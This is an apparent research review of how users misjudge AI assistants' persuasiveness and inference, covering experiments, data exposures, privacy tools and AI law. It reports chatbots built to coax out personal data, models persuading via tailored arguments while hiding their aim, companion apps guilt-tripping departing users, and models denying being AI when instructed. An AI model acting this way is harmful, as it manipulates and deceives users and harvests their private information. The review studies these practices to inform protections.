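The best-supported finding is that people follow an AI whose arguments look well informed, whether or not the claims are true. An AI's track record also affects how much people follow it, but only when they can see that record. There is little evidence that calling an AI an expert makes it more persuasive once people have read its argument.

If so, a low opinion of an assistant may protect its users less than the asymmetry claim implies. Someone who thinks of a kitchen speaker as a timer may doubt its medical knowledge, but a reply that cites three studies and gives a dosage could make it seem competent, or could persuade them without changing their opinion of it. This is a guess, because none of these experiments presented a capable language model as a simple one.

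Jones and colleagues point out that earlier studies of persuasion by language models had not systematically varied how accurate people believed the model to be, whether from a stated figure or from their own experience. Their experiments varied the accuracy people saw for themselves, but no study of persuasion by language models seems to have varied the stated figure. Yin and colleagues varied a stated figure in 2019, but their model made predictions and gave no arguments.

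The missing experiment would give all participants the same language model but describe it differently. Some would read that it answers 60% of such questions correctly and others that it answers 95%. Alternatively, some would read that it is a basic household assistant and others that it is the most advanced one available. The researchers would make half its advice wrong and not reveal the correct answers. They would measure how competent the model seemed before it said anything and again afterwards, because Khadpe's work with travel-booking bots showed that a conversation can reverse the impression a description creates.

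Half the participants should get only an answer and the other half a full argument. If the assistant's description changed how often people followed the answer but not the argument, seeming simple would limit an assistant's influence only when it gave no argument. If the description mattered in both cases, people who think of their assistant as a simple tool, such as a timer, would have some protection against its arguments too.

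## Chatbots that draw information out, and what is done with it

An assistant that seems simple could still sway people if it made good use of what they told it. Someone who mentions lithium while asking about painkillers reveals a likely diagnosis and gives the assistant worries to address and a subject to return to. Disclosure increases influence in this way only if the assistant obtains useful information and that information makes it more persuasive. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps in separate experiments.

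### Four ways of asking

Most people in the donated ChatGPT histories revealed things because they wanted help. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built chatbots to collect personal data. They made 12 chatbots by combining three language models with four ways of behaving, and randomly assigned each of 502 people to talk to one. Participants could discuss anything they liked. They knew only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot, and learned the study's real purpose afterwards.

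| How the chatbot behaved | Personal data it collected | How people reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: chatted without trying to collect anything | Almost none in most conversations | Saw little risk and rarely gave false details |
| Direct: openly asked for personal details in every reply | The most, level with the helpful chatbot | Saw more risk, trusted it less and gave more false details |
| Helpful: answered the request, then asked for details | The most, level with the direct chatbot | Much the same as for the direct chatbot |
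| Reciprocal: also sympathised, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality | Less than the direct and helpful chatbots, more than the ordinary one | Trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and rarely gave false details |

In 85% of its conversations, the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal details, so the gap between it and the other three mainly shows that people disclose more when asked. The other three asked about equally often, so the differences between them probably come from how they asked.

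In their abstract, Zhan and colleagues call the social strategy the most effective. That is true only if effectiveness includes not arousing suspicion, because the reciprocal chatbot collected fewer pieces of information than the direct and helpful ones. Its advantage was that people felt safe with it and mostly told it the truth.

Zhan and colleagues checked some answers against details that participants had already given to the recruitment company. They confirmed that 40 people had given false details: 17 to the helpful chatbot, 16 to the direct one, four to the reciprocal one and three to the ordinary one. The direct and helpful chatbots also collected more details, which gave the researchers more chances to catch a lie. The researchers did not calculate how many true details each chatbot obtained, so the direct one may still have obtained the most.

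People's comments suggest why they reacted so differently. One person said the direct chatbot made them feel interrogated. Another asked the helpful chatbot for advice about changing jobs and was annoyed when it asked for a name and age, because they had expected questions about skills. The reciprocal chatbot kept to the subject. When someone asked for honeymoon ideas, it asked how the couple had met. The participant said the couple had been 16 and that their own mother still opposed the marriage. A few people found the chatbot's stories about others fake, and one told the chatbot that it was just an AI and did not need to know.

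The largest of the three models collected more information than the two smaller ones. People noticed that it asked for too much, sometimes several things at once, but they did not reliably trust it less or see more risk in it. It also conversed more naturally and gave better advice. These results count somewhat against the claim that people confide more in a simple machine, but nobody measured how competent the models seemed, and the largest model may have collected more because it asked for more.

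Zhan and colleagues also tried a web form on 50 other people, offering a more personalised chatbot in return for their details. Only 24% gave any, compared with 97.5% and 93% of those who had talked to the two most successful chatbots. All three people who completed the whole form gave false information. But the form came before any conversation, could be skipped with a button, and showed all its questions at once. In a chat, mentioning a hobby in passing counts as disclosure. Conversation itself therefore explains only part of the difference.

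Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health problems and income. The conversations also took place in a single session run by a university, which many people have reason to trust. The trial shows that a chatbot can collect personal data without seeming suspicious, but the researchers kept the data secure and nobody used it against the participants.

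### Does personal information make a chatbot more persuasive?

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had OpenAI's models write adverts and political appeals for particular kinds of people. One prompt asked for an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, participants mostly preferred messages that matched their own traits. Extraverts, for example, liked the advert written for extraverts more, but matching adverts to people's agreeableness had no detectable effect. Telling people that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities did not detectably weaken the preference.

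Most of these gains were in how persuasive people thought a message was, which doesn't show that it persuaded them. In one experiment, people one standard deviation more extraverted than average would pay about $33 more for the phone in the advert aimed at extraverts. But in a later experiment, where each of 320 people saw only one version, matching raised ratings of the advert without reliably changing what people would pay. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that people found real political adverts from Facebook more persuasive when the text suited their personality, but it didn't measure their votes or opinions.

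Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured opinions directly. They recruited 900 people for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received information on the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who received none of this information.

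| Opponent | Change in the odds that people ended up agreeing more |
|---|---|
| Human with personal facts | 16% lower, within chance |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | 22% higher, within chance |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | 81% higher |

The 81% is a comparison with a human, so it combines the effect of facing an AI with the effect of personalisation. To isolate personalisation, one has to compare the two versions of GPT-4:

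1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or 49% higher odds.

The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* fixed a calculation error in September 2026 and changed the p-value to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower odds to 128% higher. The experiment was too small to tell whether personal facts helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

A much larger experiment found that personalisation made chatbots slightly but reliably more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They tested three ways of personalising the conversation. All three used people's existing opinions and their reasons for holding them, and two also used facts such as age and party. Personalisation increased persuasion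 by 0.43 percentage points on average and never by more than 1 point. Telling a model to give people facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

This is the best evidence that a profile adds little to political arguments, but it does not rule out larger effects elsewhere. Even the models without a profile could respond to whatever people typed, so the comparison measured only what a profile adds to a conversation. The profiles also held much less information than years of chats or an email account. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts say that their earlier null result on messages tailored to demographic groups does not show that personalisation cannot work, and that they expect other experiments to find an advantage.

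Rahman, Cowan and Desai reported one such experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026). They asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three real but unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The data supported any order. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned to it in advance, regardless of what the person preferred. It used the same evidence for everyone, but for half the participants it tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income and household.

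Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also increased the average move towards the AI's ranking from 0.98 to 1.48 steps, a modest difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. People's stated likelihood of investing in the AI's top-ranked company rose by 17.5 points out of 100 with tailoring and 16.0 without, a difference well within chance. Matching the AI's writing style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on any decision.

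The result matters for the asymmetry claim because tailoring the arguments increased the AI's influence but not its perceived competence. People rated its intelligence at 4.18 out of 5 with tailored arguments and 4.26 without, and trusted it about equally. They noticed that the tailored arguments had influenced them more, but were influenced anyway. Those who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its view, even though they thought its advice less sound than other participants did.

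Personal facts may have mattered more here than in the political experiment because they are more relevant to the decision. A person's age and income ought to affect how much risk they take with their savings, but they have less bearing on whether a policy is a good idea. However, the researchers assigned all six possible rankings equally often, so the AI used people's circumstances to justify whichever ranking it was given, rather than to choose one that suited them. A company with something to sell could do the same. Rahman and colleagues note that since June 2026 ChatGPT has let people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" for it to draw on.

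### Wrong guesses and well-chosen targets

Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two experiments on donation appeals. In both, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Appeals that matched the reader raised more than generic ones in only one experiment.

An assistant that has to guess what a user is like therefore takes a risk. Suppose a correct guess adds *g* to the effect of a message, a wrong one subtracts *l*, and the guess is right with probability *p*. Tailoring pays on average only if

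*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, or *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If tailoring to a wrong guess hurts as much as tailoring to a correct one helps, the assistant has to guess correctly more than half the time for tailoring to be useful. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama 3.3 placed users in the right age bracket 52% of the time, so tailoring to age on that basis would barely help. Better models guess more accurately, and an assistant does not need to guess what users tell it directly.

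A record of past conversations could also change how people see the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which access to earlier chats made an AI seem more like a friend and less like a tool, though their own five-day trial found little sign that memory increased reliance. If the same happens with a kitchen speaker, it would gradually seem less simple as people told it more, even though its apparent simplicity may have encouraged them to disclose things in the first place.

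All these experiments fixed the position the AI argued for and tested whether personal information improved its argument. Advertisers can also use the information to decide whom to approach. As an invented example, suppose that 1 person in 100 takes a certain drug, and that an advert for a related product persuades 5% of the people who take it and nobody else. The advert would produce about five sales if shown to 10,000 people at random, but about 500 if shown to 10,000 people who have told a chatbot they take the drug. Conversations can therefore be valuable to a company even if the small effects in the political experiment are typical.

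### When users try to leave

Some chatbots influence people without using any personal information. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so most benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye.

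The audit covered 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced none. The abstract describes the farewells as real, but GPT-4o wrote the users' earlier messages and the goodbyes came from a prepared list. The audit therefore shows how the apps respond, but not how often their customers receive such replies. It also doesn't show that the companies intended them, since a language model playing a clingy character might produce them without being instructed to.

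The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies or a blander goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Likelihood of quitting the app, out of 100 |
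|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading not to be left | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than a plain goodbye did. The abstract's figure of up to 14 times more engagement applies only to the number of messages; time in the chat rose about sixfold at most. Much of the extra engagement also came from people trying to leave. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

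The hint that there was more to say worked best and, unlike the pleading, did not make people more inclined to quit the app. People recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye but apparently did not mind much. It worked by making them curious. It was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a close relationship or many shared secrets.

The experiments showed only a small harm, the loss of a minute or so of people's time. The larger fear is that vulnerable users will come to depend on such apps, or reveal more because they stay longer, but De Freitas and colleagues measured neither. Their results do show that a chatbot can affect what people do without seeming especially competent.

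### Exposed chats, advertising and lawsuits

On 30 July 2025 the magazine Fast Company reported that a Google search could turn up thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some of them about mental health and relationships. Users had created links to share these chats and ticked a box that let search engines find them, though some probably did not realise what this meant. OpenAI removed the option the next day, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. That August, Forbes reported that Google had also indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok users had published these conversations just by pressing the share button.

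Meta built a public feed into the AI app it launched in April 2025. In June the BBC reported that people were posting sensitive questions there, apparently without knowing that strangers could read them, and that readers could trace some posts to social media accounts. Meta said that chats stayed private unless users chose to post them. The reports on all three cases established only that the conversations were public. That exposure is serious in itself for someone who has described an illness, and it could plausibly lead to blackmail or a lost job.

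Companies have also begun to use private chats for advertising. Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and adverts they see. Someone who had discussed hiking, for example, might see adverts for boots. The company said it would not target adverts using conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, and the change did not initially apply in the European Union or the United Kingdom. The announcement is evidence that Meta uses the conversations, but not that anyone has been harmed. One fear is that harmless chats will reveal sensitive facts indirectly, as the message about a hook turn and a blood test could.

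Another worry is that advertising inside assistants will bias their answers towards advertisers. OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, and the test began on 9 February. The company said it would match adverts to the conversation and, depending on users' settings, to their past chats. It also promised to label adverts, keep them away from subjects such as health and politics, and not let them affect ChatGPT's answers. Bias towards advertisers has not been documented, but users would find it hard to detect because they rarely see what the assistant would otherwise have said.

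The same could eventually apply to smart speakers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that advertising could have a role in conversations with Alexa+. If a speaker recommends a painkiller, its owner may want to know whether the manufacturer paid for the recommendation.

Courts have also obtained chats. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said the obligation ended on 26 September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. The order to keep conversations harmed users who relied on the delete button, because they lost control over when their conversations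 disappeared. OpenAI also warned about the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. Removing names does not remove every clue to who someone is, but the lawyers had to keep the material confidential, and the concern that they would identify anyone remains hypothetical.

Prosecutors have also sought to use suspects' own chats against them. In October 2025 the US Justice Department charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, and cited his use of ChatGPT as part of its evidence. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that prosecutors could use a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude about his own case. He had later shared them with his lawyers, but that did not make them confidential. If he had asked his lawyers the same questions instead, he could probably have kept those conversations out of court.

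## What protects users, and how well it works

The fraud defendant whose chats prosecutors used seems to have misjudged who could obtain the conversations. A notice that Claude is an AI would not have helped him, because he presumably knew that already. Other users misjudge what an assistant can infer about them, or how persuasive it is. A protection that corrects one of these mistakes may not correct the others, but some protections work regardless of what users believe.

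### Notices

Most notices tell users only that they are dealing with an AI. Gallegos and colleagues found that such labels barely affect how persuasive a written message is, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in live conversation. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that used one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and the third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its purpose.

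Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. People who read the instructions stayed in the conversation slightly longer than those who saw no notice, so leaving early does not explain why the chatbot persuaded them less.

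This is good evidence for the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people can resist persuasion better when they recognise it. It seems to conflict with Costello and colleagues' finding that a warning made no clear difference, but their experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Their warning also did not reveal an instruction to hide anything, and learning of such an instruction may have put people off here. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the aim, method and concealment together, so they cannot tell which mattered.

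Such a notice depends on companies being honest about what they have told their chatbots to do, and people may stop paying attention to it after seeing it many times. It could also make people discount good evidence along with bad. The experiment did not test whether they became better at telling the two apart.

Labels matter more where people can't tell what they are talking to, such as on the phone. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models would disclose that they were AI when asked directly. Under ordinary instructions, most did so nearly every time. When told to play a character, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most did so less than half the time. When told not to disclose that they were AI, every model did so less than 1.5% of the time. Even a model that always answered truthfully would protect only people who thought to ask.

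Reminding people that they're talking to a chatbot might also encourage them to confide in it. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that people are more likely to confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Similarly, people in the Ellie experiment feared judgement less when they thought a computer was in control. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could distress isolated people who depend on a chatbot for company. Both effects are plausible, but their paper was an opinion piece, and they call for research on when reminders help.

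None of these notices covers what an assistant could infer about users. Wang and colleagues, who simulated conversations about mental health, suggest ending each conversation with a summary of what it may have revealed, and offering a mode for sensitive subjects that minimizes inferences. A summary would directly address users' misjudgments of the assistant's competence, but they would see it only after they had made their disclosures. Producing it could also require the company to make inferences it would not otherwise have made.

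### Tools that remove personal details

Software can instead point out personal details and offer to remove them. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, including whether they hid it. Afterwards, one group could not edit the transcript, a second could edit it freely, and a third could also accept an AI's suggestions for replacing identifying details, such as names and places, with vaguer ones.

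| | Editing with AI suggestions | Free editing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 62 |
| Change in identifying details | 41.2% fewer | 2.6% more |
| People who reduced their identifying details | 71% | 23% |
| Edits that reduced identifying details | 95% | 19% |
| Felt that editing improved their control over privacy, out of 5 | 4.08 | 3.92 |

People who edited freely mostly corrected typos or added to their answers, yet they felt about as much in control as those who had the AI's suggestions, so a sense of control is a poor guide to whether a privacy tool works. The suggestions were also least effective for the people who had revealed the most. The quarter who had revealed the most gave about 13 identifying details each and removed 36% of them on average, while the quarter who had revealed the least gave between three and four and removed 62%.

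These people edited their answers after the chatbot had received them. Nezhad and colleagues tested a panel that appeared before a message reached the chatbot. It flagged names, email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, dates of birth and US social security numbers, and offered to delete them, blur them or replace them with fake ones. The ten computer science students in the study had shown little concern for privacy without the panel. With it, nine tried to send flagged details. Three of the nine disguised everything it flagged, five disguised some of it and one sent it all unchanged.

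The students relied on the panel to decide what was sensitive. The researchers had designed it to miss some details, such as bank account numbers, and only one student looked for these and removed them. Four others noticed or suspected such details but did nothing. Another student stopped using the panel after switching off memory and the use of chats for training, so using one protection can lead people to neglect another.

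Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, surveyed the same ten students at least a week later. All ten suggested disguising individual details to protect privacy, up from three before the study. This shows that they remembered the strategy, but not whether they used it in their own chats.

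Even a perfect tool of this kind would mainly hide the user's identity, which helps if a transcript leaks, but a company usually knows who owns the account. The tool would also do little to prevent inference because, as Wang and colleagues point out in their study of what people think models can infer, such tools cover only what users type. The message about a hook turn and a blood test contains nothing that the students' panel would have flagged. The question about ibuprofen and lithium also contains no name, and the assistant could not answer it without the word "lithium".

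### Limits on memory, storage and reuse

Limits on what companies keep and reuse protect people who misjudge an assistant, provided the limits apply by default. For example, a company that has deleted a conversation cannot use it to choose adverts, even if the user never knew this was possible. Optional settings protect far fewer people. In Nezhad and colleagues' study, none of the students looked for the memory or training settings without the panel. When the panel displayed both, four opted out of training and two switched off memory. Those two seemed unsure what switching off memory would do, and most of the others kept it on because they found it useful.

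There seem to be no experiments on how well storage limits protect people, but Zaman and Garimella's results give some indication. Their model usually needed 5% of a user's history to guess country or gender, which is about eight weeks of chats for someone who has used ChatGPT steadily for three years. Deleting chats after two months would therefore often leave enough for such guesses. A limit of less than a month could still prevent an assistant from connecting a blood test with a question about thirst a month earlier.

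A limit also has to cover inferences, which may outlast the conversations they came from. Monteiro and colleagues found that whether people accept an inference depends partly on whether the company keeps it and who else receives it. European law already partly does this. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that the stricter rules for sensitive data, such as health data, also cover information that reveals it indirectly.

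Promises to delete chats can also fail, as when a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. A promise to forget can make people more comfortable confiding, as it did when a chatbot asked about loneliness in a first conversation. If the company then keeps the conversation, those people are worse off than if it had promised nothing.

### Control over agents

An agent that writes to other people can reveal a secret its user never meant to share. In the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one group had to approve every message their agent sent, a second could only watch, and a third was asked for approval only when software detected something sensitive.

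People in the third group felt more in control than those who approved every message, though they actually had less control. They also worried less about privacy and trusted the agent more. The researchers suggest that constant requests for approval tire people out. Afterwards, 68% of the third group correctly recognised whether the agent had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. With about 150 people in each group, differences of this size could be due to chance.

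The detector rarely raised a false alarm, but the paper's figures imply that it missed about 61 of 376 messages with sensitive content, or roughly one in six. An agent that asks only when it detects a risk would send those messages without asking. A safer approach is to keep sensitive information from the agent. Participants whose agent could not see anything they had marked as sensitive worried less than those whose agent could see everything. This approach does not rely on anyone spotting a leak, but it requires users to know in advance what is sensitive.

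People's preferences about what an agent should share are also hard to predict. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 169 Americans situations such as someone telling a mutual friend how a survivor of domestic violence was doing. Each situation came with nine versions of the message, from a vague remark about an unnamed friend to a detailed account that named her. Participants imagined being the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about, and marked which versions they would be comfortable with.

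People were less comfortable with messages that identified someone when an AI agent sent them instead of a person, though they were not less accepting of agent-sent messages overall. The difference was clearest among recipients. When a sender shared their own information, recipients were about 28 to 30 percentage points less likely to accept a version that included a name if an agent had sent it.

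Two people in the same role and situation agreed on only 59% of the versions on average, compared with 50% by chance. The same person's answers to two different situations matched 64% of the time. No single default would suit most people, and an agent could not safely treat what its user allowed last week as acceptable today. The situations were imagined, however, and people may be stricter or laxer about messages sent in their own name.

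### Should a medical interviewer seem simple?

If designers make a chatbot that takes medical histories seem simple, patients may answer more honestly, but they may also fail to realise what it can infer or what will happen to their answers.

The argument for making a chatbot seem simple is that patients are safer when they answer honestly. A surgeon who doesn't know how much a patient drinks may be unprepared for alcohol withdrawal after an operation. In Schuetzler and colleagues' experiment, students reported being drunk more often to the less responsive chatbot. If those answers were closer to the truth, a chatbot that seemed more capable would leave doctors less well informed.

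The argument against this is that patients cannot properly consent to something they do not understand. Someone who thinks a chatbot is just a form may mention things that a more careful person would leave out, and a capable model could draw conclusions from them. Patients who found this out later might also stop being honest with the next chatbot, or with their doctor.

How serious the dilemma is depends on why people open up. If a machine has to seem unintelligent for people to open up, honesty about its abilities will make them somewhat less candid. But the evidence for this comes mainly from that one experiment, and the people Ellie interviewed seemed to care more about whether a person was listening. If so, a chatbot could keep its questions plain and still explain accurately what it can infer.

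Li and colleagues offer some support for this. They told people before the interview that they would be able to edit their answers, which might have made them more guarded. But answers from people who edited with AI suggestions scored 4.95 out of 8 for quality, compared with 4.92 for people who could not edit. The score measured how relevant, clear and specific the answers were, not whether they were true. Job interviews are also a less sensitive subject than drinking.

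In a clinic, a doctor will see the answers, and telling patients so might make them less candid. Soldiers, for example, reported fewer symptoms on an official form than on an anonymous one. Telling patients still seems worthwhile, because they need to know who will read what they say. A plain-looking interviewer is easier to justify when only the doctors treating the patient will use the answers than when a company also keeps them to build a profile.

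### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment also gave companies more time to mark AI-generated content from systems already on the market, but AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that it did not delay the duty to inform people.

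The duty addresses only the risk that people mistake an AI for a human. It does not apply where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they were talking to an AI, as the owner of a kitchen speaker normally would. It also does not require companies to reveal a chatbot's persuasive purpose, which is the kind of notice that worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots but make advertisers name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to target people.

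The AI Act's ban on manipulation goes further, because it applies whether or not people know they are talking to a machine. It covers subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or a disability, in harmful ways. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission said enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Companies that make the most advanced models must also take measures against harmful manipulation.

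These rules could protect someone who underestimates a capable assistant, but only from serious abuse. If a companion app keeps people chatting for another minute, that would probably not count as significant harm. An assistant that quietly infers an illness is not necessarily manipulating anyone, so the ban may not apply to it.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must state that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. They need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue. The notices are meant to keep users from mistaking a chatbot for a human, while the suicide procedure protects users whatever they believe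 about the chatbot. The law does not require operators to explain what a chatbot can infer.

SB 243 also exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user across conversations nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that sets timers fits this description, but it may no longer qualify if it starts remembering its owner's conversations, even if it looks the same and its owner still thinks of it as a timer.

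The US Federal Trade Commission has come closest to asking whether users misjudge what chatbots can do. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to answer questions about their companion chatbots, particularly their effects on children and teenagers. It asked what the companies tell users and parents about the chatbots' capabilities and risks, how they make money from keeping users engaged, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The inquiry does not itself require the companies to tell users anything more.
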